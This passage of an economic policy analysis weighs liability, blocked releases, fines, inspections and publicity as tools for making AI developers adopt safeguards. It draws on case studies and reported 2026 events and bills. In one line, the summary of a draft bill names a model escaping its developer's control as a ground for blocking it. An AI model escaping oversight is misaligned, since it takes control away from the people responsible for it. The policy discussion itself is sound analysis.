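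In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials and components. A supplier qualifies if it didn't help design, test or make the implant and if what it supplied wasn't defective. Suppliers won all five court cases that tested the law in its first 18 years. Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices within four or five years of the law's passage. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because manufacturers had also found other materials and offered suppliers stronger contracts and insurance.

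An AI developer could abandon a risky market in the same way. Suppose the developer in the running example earns $20 million a year from medical start-ups but expects their customers' lawsuits to cost it $30 million. It could ban medical uses and lose only 0.1 percent of its revenue. Galasso and Luo say this might happen in AI because the harms are hard to predict and many of the businesses building products are small enough to go bankrupt.

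But the 1998 law protected companies that had little control over the finished product. DuPont supplied material for Vitek's jaw implants but didn't design them, whereas an AI developer largely determines through training how a chatbot answers a medical question. Companies that sell chips or rent out computing power are more like DuPont. The implant evidence supports protecting them when they play no part in designing the AI product, as long as the developer remains liable.

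### How liability affects research

The economists Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that product liability could encourage research as well as discourage it. Among large American manufacturers in the 1980s, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research and development relative to their sales when those costs were low or moderate, but the effect reversed when they were very high. At the average level, liability costs raised this spending by 15 percent. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid claims of defective design.

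These comparisons are between companies, and those with riskier products might have done more research anyway. Galasso and Luo found stronger support in an earlier study of medical malpractice. When American states reduced doctors' liability, companies patented fewer medical devices, apparently because doctors had less reason to demand safer equipment. That counts in favor of the RISE Act, which leaves professionals liable and so preserves their demand for safer AI.

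Lawsuits can still delay particular products. Galasso and Luo found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that companies introduced fewer new devices in categories that attracted lawsuits, even when they hadn't been sued. The companies' introductions in other categories didn't decline, and neither did their patenting.

AI developers are probably still at the low end of Viscusi and Moore's range, since no chatbot case against OpenAI or Character.AI has reached trial. Even the fifty $10 million payments in the earlier example would cost the developer only 2.5 percent of a year's revenue. More liability is therefore more likely to encourage research than to suppress it, but not necessarily research on safety. AI developers already spend enormous sums making models more capable, and total research spending could rise while safety's share stayed the same.

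The aircraft and implant studies also used far more data than would be available for a law like SB 3444. The aircraft in Helland and Tabarrok's study had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone, enough to detect an 11 percent change. If immunity made an AI catastrophe 11 percent more likely, researchers could not detect the increase by counting catastrophes.

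## Losing sales instead of paying fines: blocked releases and government purchasing

A government can also keep a model off the market until its developer makes it safer. The developer pays no fine but loses sales, and the loss can quickly exceed the largest fine in any state law on frontier models.

### What a month without the newest model costs

The developer in the running example has $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $1.67 billion a month. Suppose its newest model brings in 40 percent of that, and a regulator orders the model off the market. If half of the spending on that model moves to the developer's older models and half goes to rivals, the developer loses a fifth of its sales, or about $333 million a month. After 55 days it has lost more than the EU's maximum fine of $600 million.

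The table shows how far the $100 million safeguard would have to lower the chance of a block to pay for itself.

| Length of the block | Lost sales | Necessary reduction in the chance of a block |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | About $200 million | About 50 percentage points |
| One month | $333 million | 30 points |
| Three months | $1 billion | 10 points |
| Six months | $2 billion | 5 points |

Customers may not return when the block ends. If those who switched during a one-month block stayed away for a year, the developer would lose $4 billion in revenue. It would lose less than that in profit, because it could use its idle chips for research. Blocking a model before release also tends to cost the developer less than withdrawing it later, because no customers depend on it yet.

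Unlike a fine, a block takes a useful product away from people who did nothing wrong. A bank using the model to find flaws in its own software would have to stop. But a block also protects the public immediately. Blocks therefore make most sense for large and urgent dangers, and the European Commission likewise mentions recalling models only in extreme cases.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald, and both models were offline within hours.

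SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the letter barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The government did not publish the order, but Anthropic said it cited "national security authorities," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Officials had become more worried about AI-powered hacking since April, when Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model with what Bullock calls unprecedented cyber capabilities. Export controls normally govern transfers of sensitive technology, but Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick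 extended them to the mere use of a model.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a license, and that Fable 5 returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. But Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

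Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an estimate of what the withdrawal cost. An 18-day block would cost the developer in the example about $200 million, but Anthropic probably lost less because its models were so new that few customers can have depended on them. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race and noted that it had reported two profitable quarters in a row.

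The secrecy weakened the order's effect on other developers, because without knowing what Anthropic did wrong, they can't tell which safeguard would make a block less likely. If a developer believes it has a 20 percent chance of a one-month block whatever it does, its expected loss is $67 million, but it has no reason to spend money on safety because that wouldn't reduce the loss.

### Voluntary testing that works like a license

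Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for voluntary cooperation. It set up a clearinghouse for companies to share information about software vulnerabilities, and a framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme that no statute authorized.

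Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group vetted by the government. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process should become "the long-term default," according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company.

In October 2026, Lawfare, a website on national security law, called the result of these two interventions a de facto licensing system despite the order's disclaimer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made the same argument in June. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only.

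If sharing a model early delays its release by a month, the developer in the example loses up to $333 million. If refusing to share it leads to a three-month block, the developer loses $1 billion. Refusing costs more on average if it raises the chance of such a block by more than about 33 percentage points. Sharing would usually cost less than $333 million, because the developer can run its own final tests during the same month. The developer might eventually win in court, but its customers could have moved to a rival by then.

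The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that controls whether a developer can earn revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety. A government can test models without having this power. The law firm King & Spalding describes a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models for testing, but would not make release depend on the results. Under that bill, officials would learn about dangerous models but would need another law to block their release.

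### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wants Congress to write the power to block models into law. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published the same month as the withdrawal, proposes letting an agency fine developers, forbid new releases, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. It also proposes civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, unlike California's penalties, which have a fixed maximum.

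On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill based on the framework. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could seek to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington, D.C., would decide whether to block a model, and that no other federal agency could suspend one.

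Under the draft bill, independent evaluators would check developers and their models and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

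Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated as a draft in June and introduced in July. Anthropic's version lets evaluators certify themselves, so Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. It also never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the law if it turned out to be too weak.

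The standard for blocking a model drew the most criticism. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. He thinks a court order would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

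The word "imminent" could also cause problems, because a model that gives good instructions for making a pathogen may be dangerous for months before anyone can prove that an attack is close.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

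The case for involving a judge is stronger than critics allow, because Commerce would have had to present evidence for its June order and other developers might have learned what the problem was. But a demanding court process also deters developers less. Suppose officials notice a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. If they can block it for three months on their own authority, the developer's expected loss is $200 million, twice the cost of the safeguard. If they must also win in court and succeed one time in four, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and the developer saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

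Anthropic's June framework offered a compromise that would weaken deterrence less. The agency could block a release in an emergency, but the block would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework also suggested licensing and rating evaluators and assigning them to developers at random, which would answer Bullock's objection.

### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

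In November, Anthropic's chief executive outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training and would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

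This wait would cost a developer less than a blocked release, because the developer could still sell the model and would face limits only on using it in its own research. The wait would also apply to every leading developer, like the common rule in Gan's racing model, so none would lose its place in the race.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the outline was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture," meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Critics on the left have a similar worry. Karpf objected to Amodei's September essay, his first on the subject, arguing that the company in the lead shouldn't decide how fast everyone may go. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks the government should regulate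 AI but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

A rule isn't wrong just because a company has an interest in it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which criticized SB 53 as too weak, joined other groups in asking Senate leaders for mandatory independent audits, which Amodei also supports. But the groups wanted the government to set the safety standards and states to remain free to pass stricter rules. Anthropic's October draft meets neither condition, so it is stronger evidence of regulatory capture than Amodei's outline is.

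Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These rules would burden Anthropic and its largest competitors but exempt most start-ups, whereas a company trying to keep small rivals out would want the opposite.

### The Schatz–Warner bill and fines that grow by the day

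Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Schatz told Grube (2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*) that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens.

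A daily fine makes delay expensive, so it suits violations that a developer can correct, such as a missing risk assessment. It works less well for expensive safeguards. One violation would cost the developer in the example at most $91 million in a year, slightly less than the $100 million safeguard, though fines for ten violations at once would reach $100 million in 40 days.

The daily fine is also far below the roughly $11 million a day that the developer would lose by withdrawing its newest model. If the fine were the only penalty, the developer would save money by ignoring an order to withdraw the model.

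A bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set much higher penalties. Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. A fine of $20 million a day would make withdrawing the newest model cheaper than defying the order. But if the order covered all of the developer's models, obeying it would cost more than the fine, almost $55 million a day in lost sales. A court could still hold executives in contempt, which may worry them more than the fine.

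*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so Schatz and Warner may have a better chance if they reintroduce their bill.

### When the government is the customer

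Governments can refuse to buy from a developer without banning its products. American agencies have used purchasing to encourage safer products before. In the mid-1980s, when few cars had airbags, the federal government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with them, which gave Ford a guaranteed market for a feature that most private buyers weren't yet asking for. Since 2011, a federal program called FedRAMP has set security requirements for cloud services that agencies use.

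A similar rule could require AI suppliers to pass an independent audit or show that they isolate models during testing. The government would need no new power over private sales. But one contract is a modest incentive for a large developer. Anthropic's collapsed Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware, which is 1 percent of the example developer's annual revenue. Even if the whole $200 million were profit, the $100 million safeguard would have to raise the chance of winning such a contract by 50 percentage points to break even.

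The effect is larger if private buyers copy the government's requirements, or if the developer sells everyone the same model. It is smaller if the developer makes a special version for the government, as Anthropic has done for customers that handle classified information.

In early 2026, the Pentagon used its purchasing power against Anthropic's safeguards. It designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The label also restricts defense contractors' use of those models in Pentagon work. OpenAI had signed the kind of deal Anthropic resisted, according to techyes (2026).

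Explaining the Pentagon's objection, a senior official told Axios' *AI+ Government* that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. An army has good reason to avoid equipment that its maker could restrict during an operation, and voters didn't elect Anthropic to decide how the country fights. But the Pentagon could have met that concern by buying from someone else. The designation also put other business at risk.

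Courts have disagreed about the designation. A federal judge called it "Orwellian," and in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, however, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

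The dispute increased C, the cost of a safeguard, for a developer deciding on safeguards. If the developer loses $200 million in profit by keeping a limit on military use, the limit costs $200 million plus the engineering. Even a company that agrees with Anthropic now has a reason to leave such limits out of its contracts.

Congress could remove that disadvantage by setting the limits itself. The Senate's draft defense bill would require human judgment in the use of lethal force and ban using AI to monitor or track individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Every supplier would then work under the same restrictions, so none would lose a contract by insisting on them.

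Within a few months, the same administration excluded Anthropic from defense work for restricting its models too much and took two models offline because it considered them too dangerous. Each decision could be defended on its own, but together they made it hard for a developer to predict which safeguards the government would reward. Government agencies were also divided. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others were trying to expand access to them.

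Some observers suspect that the June order continued the Pentagon dispute. The government's pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggests that it had broader security concerns, but outsiders can't know without seeing the order. Anthropic's framework would make such suspicions easier to test, because an agency could act only on listed violations, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and would face a quick court challenge if it broke either rule. The same rules would also work for government purchasing decisions.

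### Who gains when a model is excluded

In the running example, rivals gain most of the $333 million a month that the blocked developer loses. If those rivals have better safeguards, the block rewards them for safety. For this to work, the test must measure safeguards reasonably well, and the regulator must apply it to every model of similar capability. Public ratings could also direct private customers to safer developers, without a ban.

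A block on release can instead protect large incumbents if passing the test costs every company about the same. A $20 million approval process would cost the developer in the example 0.1 percent of its annual revenue, but it would cost a company with $100 million in revenue 20 percent. AEI warns that licensing could keep out the next generation of innovators. Exempting small developers, as Anthropic's framework does, reduces this problem, but the exemption would also cover a small company that trains a dangerous model.

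Slow approvals also favor the market leader, even when fees are low. If every new model waits three months, customers have three more months to build their software around the leader's existing model. A regulator could limit this advantage by setting a short deadline for its decisions and reviewing existing models by the same standard.

RANE argues that American limits on release and export could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. The June order was especially likely to have that effect because it cut off customers in allied countries. A foreign company that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese open-weight one, and no American official can require safeguards on that copy. Few customers will probably switch during a short block if the American model is much better, but the risk grows as the block lengthens and Chinese models improve.

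A ban on sales within the United States would avoid some of this problem if it also covered imported models, but it couldn't stop people from running weights they had already downloaded. Government purchasing rules are less affected, because an American agency that rejects an unsafe domestic model is unlikely to buy a Chinese one instead.

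## What fines, inspections and publicity did for cars and workplaces

No AI safety law has been in force long enough to show whether its penalties work. But American regulators have fined carmakers and inspected workplaces for decades, and economists have measured some of the effects.

### Carmakers that paid the fine every year

A 1975 law requires each carmaker's new vehicles to reach a minimum average fuel economy. Until 2025, a company that missed the standard could owe a fine to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. NHTSA's *Civil Penalties* (2022) gives the formula:

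fine = rate × shortfall in tenths of a mile per gallon × number of vehicles

From 1997 the fine was $5.50 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. A company whose 100,000 cars fell short by an average of one mile per gallon owed $5.5 million, or $55 per car. The rate had risen to $17 by 2024, according to Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, so the same shortfall would have cost $17 million. Companies covered most of their shortfalls with credits, which they earned by beating the standard in another year or bought from a rival that had beaten it.

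Some carmakers paid the fines instead of complying. NHTSA's *Summary of CAFE Fines Collected* (2012) lists about $819 million in fines for model years 1983 to 2010. Porsche paid for 26 model years in a row, BMW for 20 and Mercedes-Benz for 16. BMW paid about $245 million of that total. Ford, General Motors (GM), Toyota and Honda paid nothing.

A luxury carmaker that fell short by 2.5 miles per gallon owed about $138 per car, an amount few of its buyers would notice in the price. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), a trade group, told NHTSA that companies could pay the penalty as "a legitimate compliance option."

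Ford and GM could have paid fines at the same low rate, so the fine alone doesn't explain why they complied. In *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, Jacobsen (2012) adds to the fine a fixed cost of breaking the rule, which covers legal trouble, lost political influence and damage to the company's image. This cost was probably lower for foreign makers of fast cars in the United States. When the American companies built fewer large, powerful cars to meet the standard, the companies that paid fines sold more of them, which canceled part of the fuel savings.

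American companies eventually paid too. GM paid $128 million for model years 2016 and 2017, and Chrysler's owner, Stellantis, paid almost $600 million for 2016 through 2020, according to *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (Shepardson, 2025). The standards had become stricter by then, so paying the fixed penalty had apparently become cheaper than complying.

A fine that works as a price can make sense if it covers the harm done. Over 150,000 miles, a car that gets 26.5 miles per gallon instead of 27.5 burns about 206 more gallons, so the $55 fine came to about 27 cents for each extra gallon. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of climate damage comes to about $1.70 per gallon, so on that estimate the fine was much too low. For some AI safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a biological weapon, legislators probably don't want developers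 to have the option of paying instead of complying, however large the fine.

### What followed when Congress cut the fine to zero

In July 2025 Congress set the maximum fuel-economy fine at $0. The standards stayed in force, and Sidley points out that companies still had to report their average fuel economy and could be fined for reporting it inaccurately. NHTSA told carmakers they would owe nothing for model years back to 2022. A company that had spent money to meet the 2022 standard was therefore worse off than a rival that had ignored it. AI developers that expect Congress to override state laws have a similar reason to wait before spending money on compliance.

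The market for credits shrank quickly. Tesla, which makes only electric cars, earned $2.8 billion worldwide from regulatory credits in 2024. In one quarter of 2026 it earned $146 million, 67 percent less than a year earlier, ArenaEV reports. Carmakers that missed the standard had been paying Tesla for beating it, a reward that an ordinary fine wouldn't have provided.

The effect on cars is harder to isolate. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Ford planned to rely more on gasoline and hybrid models as federal emissions goals eased. But a tax credit for electric cars had also just expired, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that sales then fell. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so most of the cars on sale in 2026 were designed while the fine still applied.

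The government then lowered the standards themselves. CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026) reports that the new rules should bring the average to 34.9 miles per gallon by model year 2031, instead of the 50.4 regulators had projected. NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) even changes the standards for model years 2022 to 2026.

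Large fines had created pressure to weaken the standards before. In 2023 NHTSA estimated that a proposed increase in the standards would cost the industry $14 billion in fines. The final version was easier to meet, with projected fines of at most $1.83 billion for 2027 through 2031. A legislature that ties heavy fines to an AI safety standard should expect developers to lobby for a lower standard as well as a lower fine.

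### Can a fine make behavior worse?

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire comes from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini counted how many parents collected their children late over 20 weeks in 1998. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parent came at least ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centers dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

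| Average late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centers without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine how the center would punish lateness. Before it, a parent who was often late didn't know what the center might do, and might have feared that it would expel the child. In their account, the fine led parents to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the centers dropped the fine. Another common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but once there was a fine they felt they were paying for a service.

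*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same result in ten centers. The result did not hold in the 32 after-school centers run by Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris, which Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied in *La construction d’une sanction*. The town began fining late parents in January 2013, and late pickups fell from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Parents had helped design the fine, and the town explained that it was needed because lateness caused trouble for staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Deschamps and Pénin credit these features, but a comparison of two years in one town can't show which of them mattered.

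In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the Haifa experiment into an online survey. Respondents said a fine would make them late less often, but these predictions are weaker evidence than what parents did in Haifa. Gneezy and Rustichini never claimed that every fine backfires, and they thought a very large one would probably have stopped parents from coming late.

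The explanation based on information applies more easily to companies than the one based on guilt. A developer that fears a severe but unknown response may be more careful than one that knows the maximum fine is $1 million. The French fine also resembles the penalties in the EU's AI Act, which rise with a company's revenue and can be accompanied by removal from the market.

### The General Motors ignition switch

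GM sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position during a drive, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. The company admitted it had known of the problem for more than ten years before it recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014 (Barajas, 2014, *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects*).

Carmakers must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days. GM failed to do so and paid $35 million, the legal maximum and a record at the time, according to the Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty*. The fine equaled about two hours of GM's revenue. GM's other costs were much higher because the settlement with NHTSA didn't protect it from criminal charges or other claims, as Foley's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims* notes.

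| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| A better switch, at GM's 2005 estimate of about 90 cents per car | $2.3 million for 2.6 million cars |
| NHTSA's fine | $35 million |
| GM's compensation fund for victims | About $595 million |
| Settlement of federal criminal charges, 2015 | $900 million |
| GM's recalls in 2014, including those for other defects | About $2.8 billion |

Barajas reported 13 known deaths in May 2014, but the compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124.

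Even the capped fine was 15 times the cost of better switches. A 7 percent chance of paying it would have justified buying them, and with the criminal settlement and the fund included, a chance of about 0.15 percent would have been enough. GM's failure is therefore hard to explain as a calculated decision to accept the penalty. A larger fine does little when the people choosing a part don't recognize the danger, and GM's internal investigation found that engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience and had not understood that it also disabled the airbags.

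The $35 million cap on fines mattered more after GM had sold the cars. By then GM could fix the switches only through a recall, which would cost far more than fitting better ones in the factory, and the capped fine gave it little reason to start one promptly. AI developers face a similar decision when they discover a dangerous weakness in a model that millions of people already use.

Congress tripled the maximum fine for one series of violations to $105 million in December 2015, and inflation adjustments had raised it to about $139 million by 2025. The same law lets the government pay car company employees who report serious safety violations 10 to 30 percent of penalties above $1 million. NHTSA also pursued companies that failed to report deaths and injuries. In January 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million, twice the maximum at the time, partly because it had not reported more than 1,700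 claims of death or injury.

Carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, nearly three times as many as in 2013. GM's recalls and defective airbags from the supplier Takata made up much of the total. The increase came before Congress raised the cap on fines, so the higher cap can't have caused it. Publicity, a criminal investigation and closer scrutiny from NHTSA are more likely causes.

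### Random inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit dangerous workplaces. Injuries there may stay high even if the visits help, and may fall after a bad year regardless of the visits. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random from companies in high-hazard industries.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected companies had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or company survival.

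Inspections might have made workers less willing to report injuries, but an expensive injury is harder to hide than a bruise, so the large fall in costs suggests that safety really improved. A bigger limitation is that the study covers fairly small companies in dangerous industries. The same economists later studied random inspections by the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), at workplaces with high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial, puts those rates at two to four times the national average. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of 9 percent. The economists estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing sites better.

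Inspectors could impose only modest fines, at most $25,000 for an ordinary serious violation during most of the period in the California study. Inspectors also point out hazards that managers have missed, so part of the benefit may have come from their advice. Such advice would have been useful at GM, where the engineers had misunderstood what the switch could do.

### One press release and 210 inspections

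In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases about safety violators to local newspapers and trade publications. It issued one when the fines reached about $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A factory that owed $41,000 had probably behaved much like one that owed $39,000, but OSHA publicized only the larger fine. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine.

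Other employers in the same area and industry improved their compliance by 73 percent after a press release, Talking Biz News reports, and their workers had fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement. Employers seem to have feared that their workers would react by, for example, demanding higher pay or turning to a union for help.

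OSHA had to inspect a workplace before it had any violations to announce, so the comparison with 210 inspections doesn't mean that press releases can replace inspectors. Press releases may also have less effect today. The American Economic Association notes that unions and local newspapers have weakened, though workers can use social media to publicize bad practices.

AI companies may be unusually sensitive to this kind of publicity because they compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety and could easily move to a rival. But while a factory worker who reads about a nearby accident worries about being injured too, the people at risk from an AI model are mostly outside the company. Its employees may also own shares that gain value when it releases models faster.

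### Crash-test ratings

A safety rating can help customers choose a safer product without a fine or a law. In 1997 the European testing program Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100, a small British car, one star out of four for protecting adults. Sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making it. This is weak evidence about buyers in general, because the car's basic design dated from 1980 and would have needed replacing soon anyway.

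There is better evidence that ratings change designs. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private American group funded by insurers, introduced a test in which a quarter of a car's front end hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Only three of the first 11 cars tested performed acceptably, although all 11 met federal safety standards. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of the redesigned models earned the top rating.

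But the institute had tested only the driver's side. In 2016 it crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating, and only one did as well on that side. The institute began rating the passenger's side the next year, which gave manufacturers a reason to strengthen it too. AI developers could respond to a published safety test similarly, fixing the failures it measures and leaving similar ones unfixed. A regulator would need to keep some tests secret and change them often.

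### What AI regulators would need

These cases suggest that the size of the fine mattered less than whether anyone checked and whether the public found out. But fines still mattered. Inspections and press releases had more effect because a violation could cost a company money, and fuel-economy fines failed to change some companies partly because they were so low.

Jacobsen's fixed cost helps show how fines, inspections and publicity work together. Suppose the developer in the running example faces a $1 million fine and a 10 percent chance that officials catch and publicize a violation. The $100 million safeguard pays for itself only if public exposure would cost the developer another $999 million. If inspections raised the chance to 50 percent, $199 million would be enough, or about 1 percent of the developer's annual revenue. Inspections and publicity therefore make each other more effective.

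An AI regulator would find it harder to learn whether these measures worked. Levine and colleagues could count injuries because California employers had to insure their workers, and NHTSA has recorded every fatal road crash since 1975. No agency keeps a comparable count of people harmed by AI, and laws like California's SB 53 require reports of only the most serious incidents. There are also too few frontier developers for a trial with 409 companies in each group. Regulators could instead inspect how randomly chosen hospitals or banks use AI, then compare what happens to their patients or customers with what happens at those not inspected.

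Car regulators also have tests that different laboratories can repeat with similar results. AI testers often disagree about what to measure, and a test can become too easy within months. Companies can cheat even on a standard test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Trained inspectors may be the hardest to find. A factory inspector can see that a saw has no guard, whereas someone inspecting an AI developer needs access to its internal systems and the skill to find weaknesses its own engineers missed. Developers pay people with that skill far more than a government agency can. Illinois partly avoids this problem by making developers hire outside auditors, but an annual audit gives a company time to prepare. Unannounced visits could begin with easier checks, such as whether the machines used for dangerous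 tests can reach the internet.
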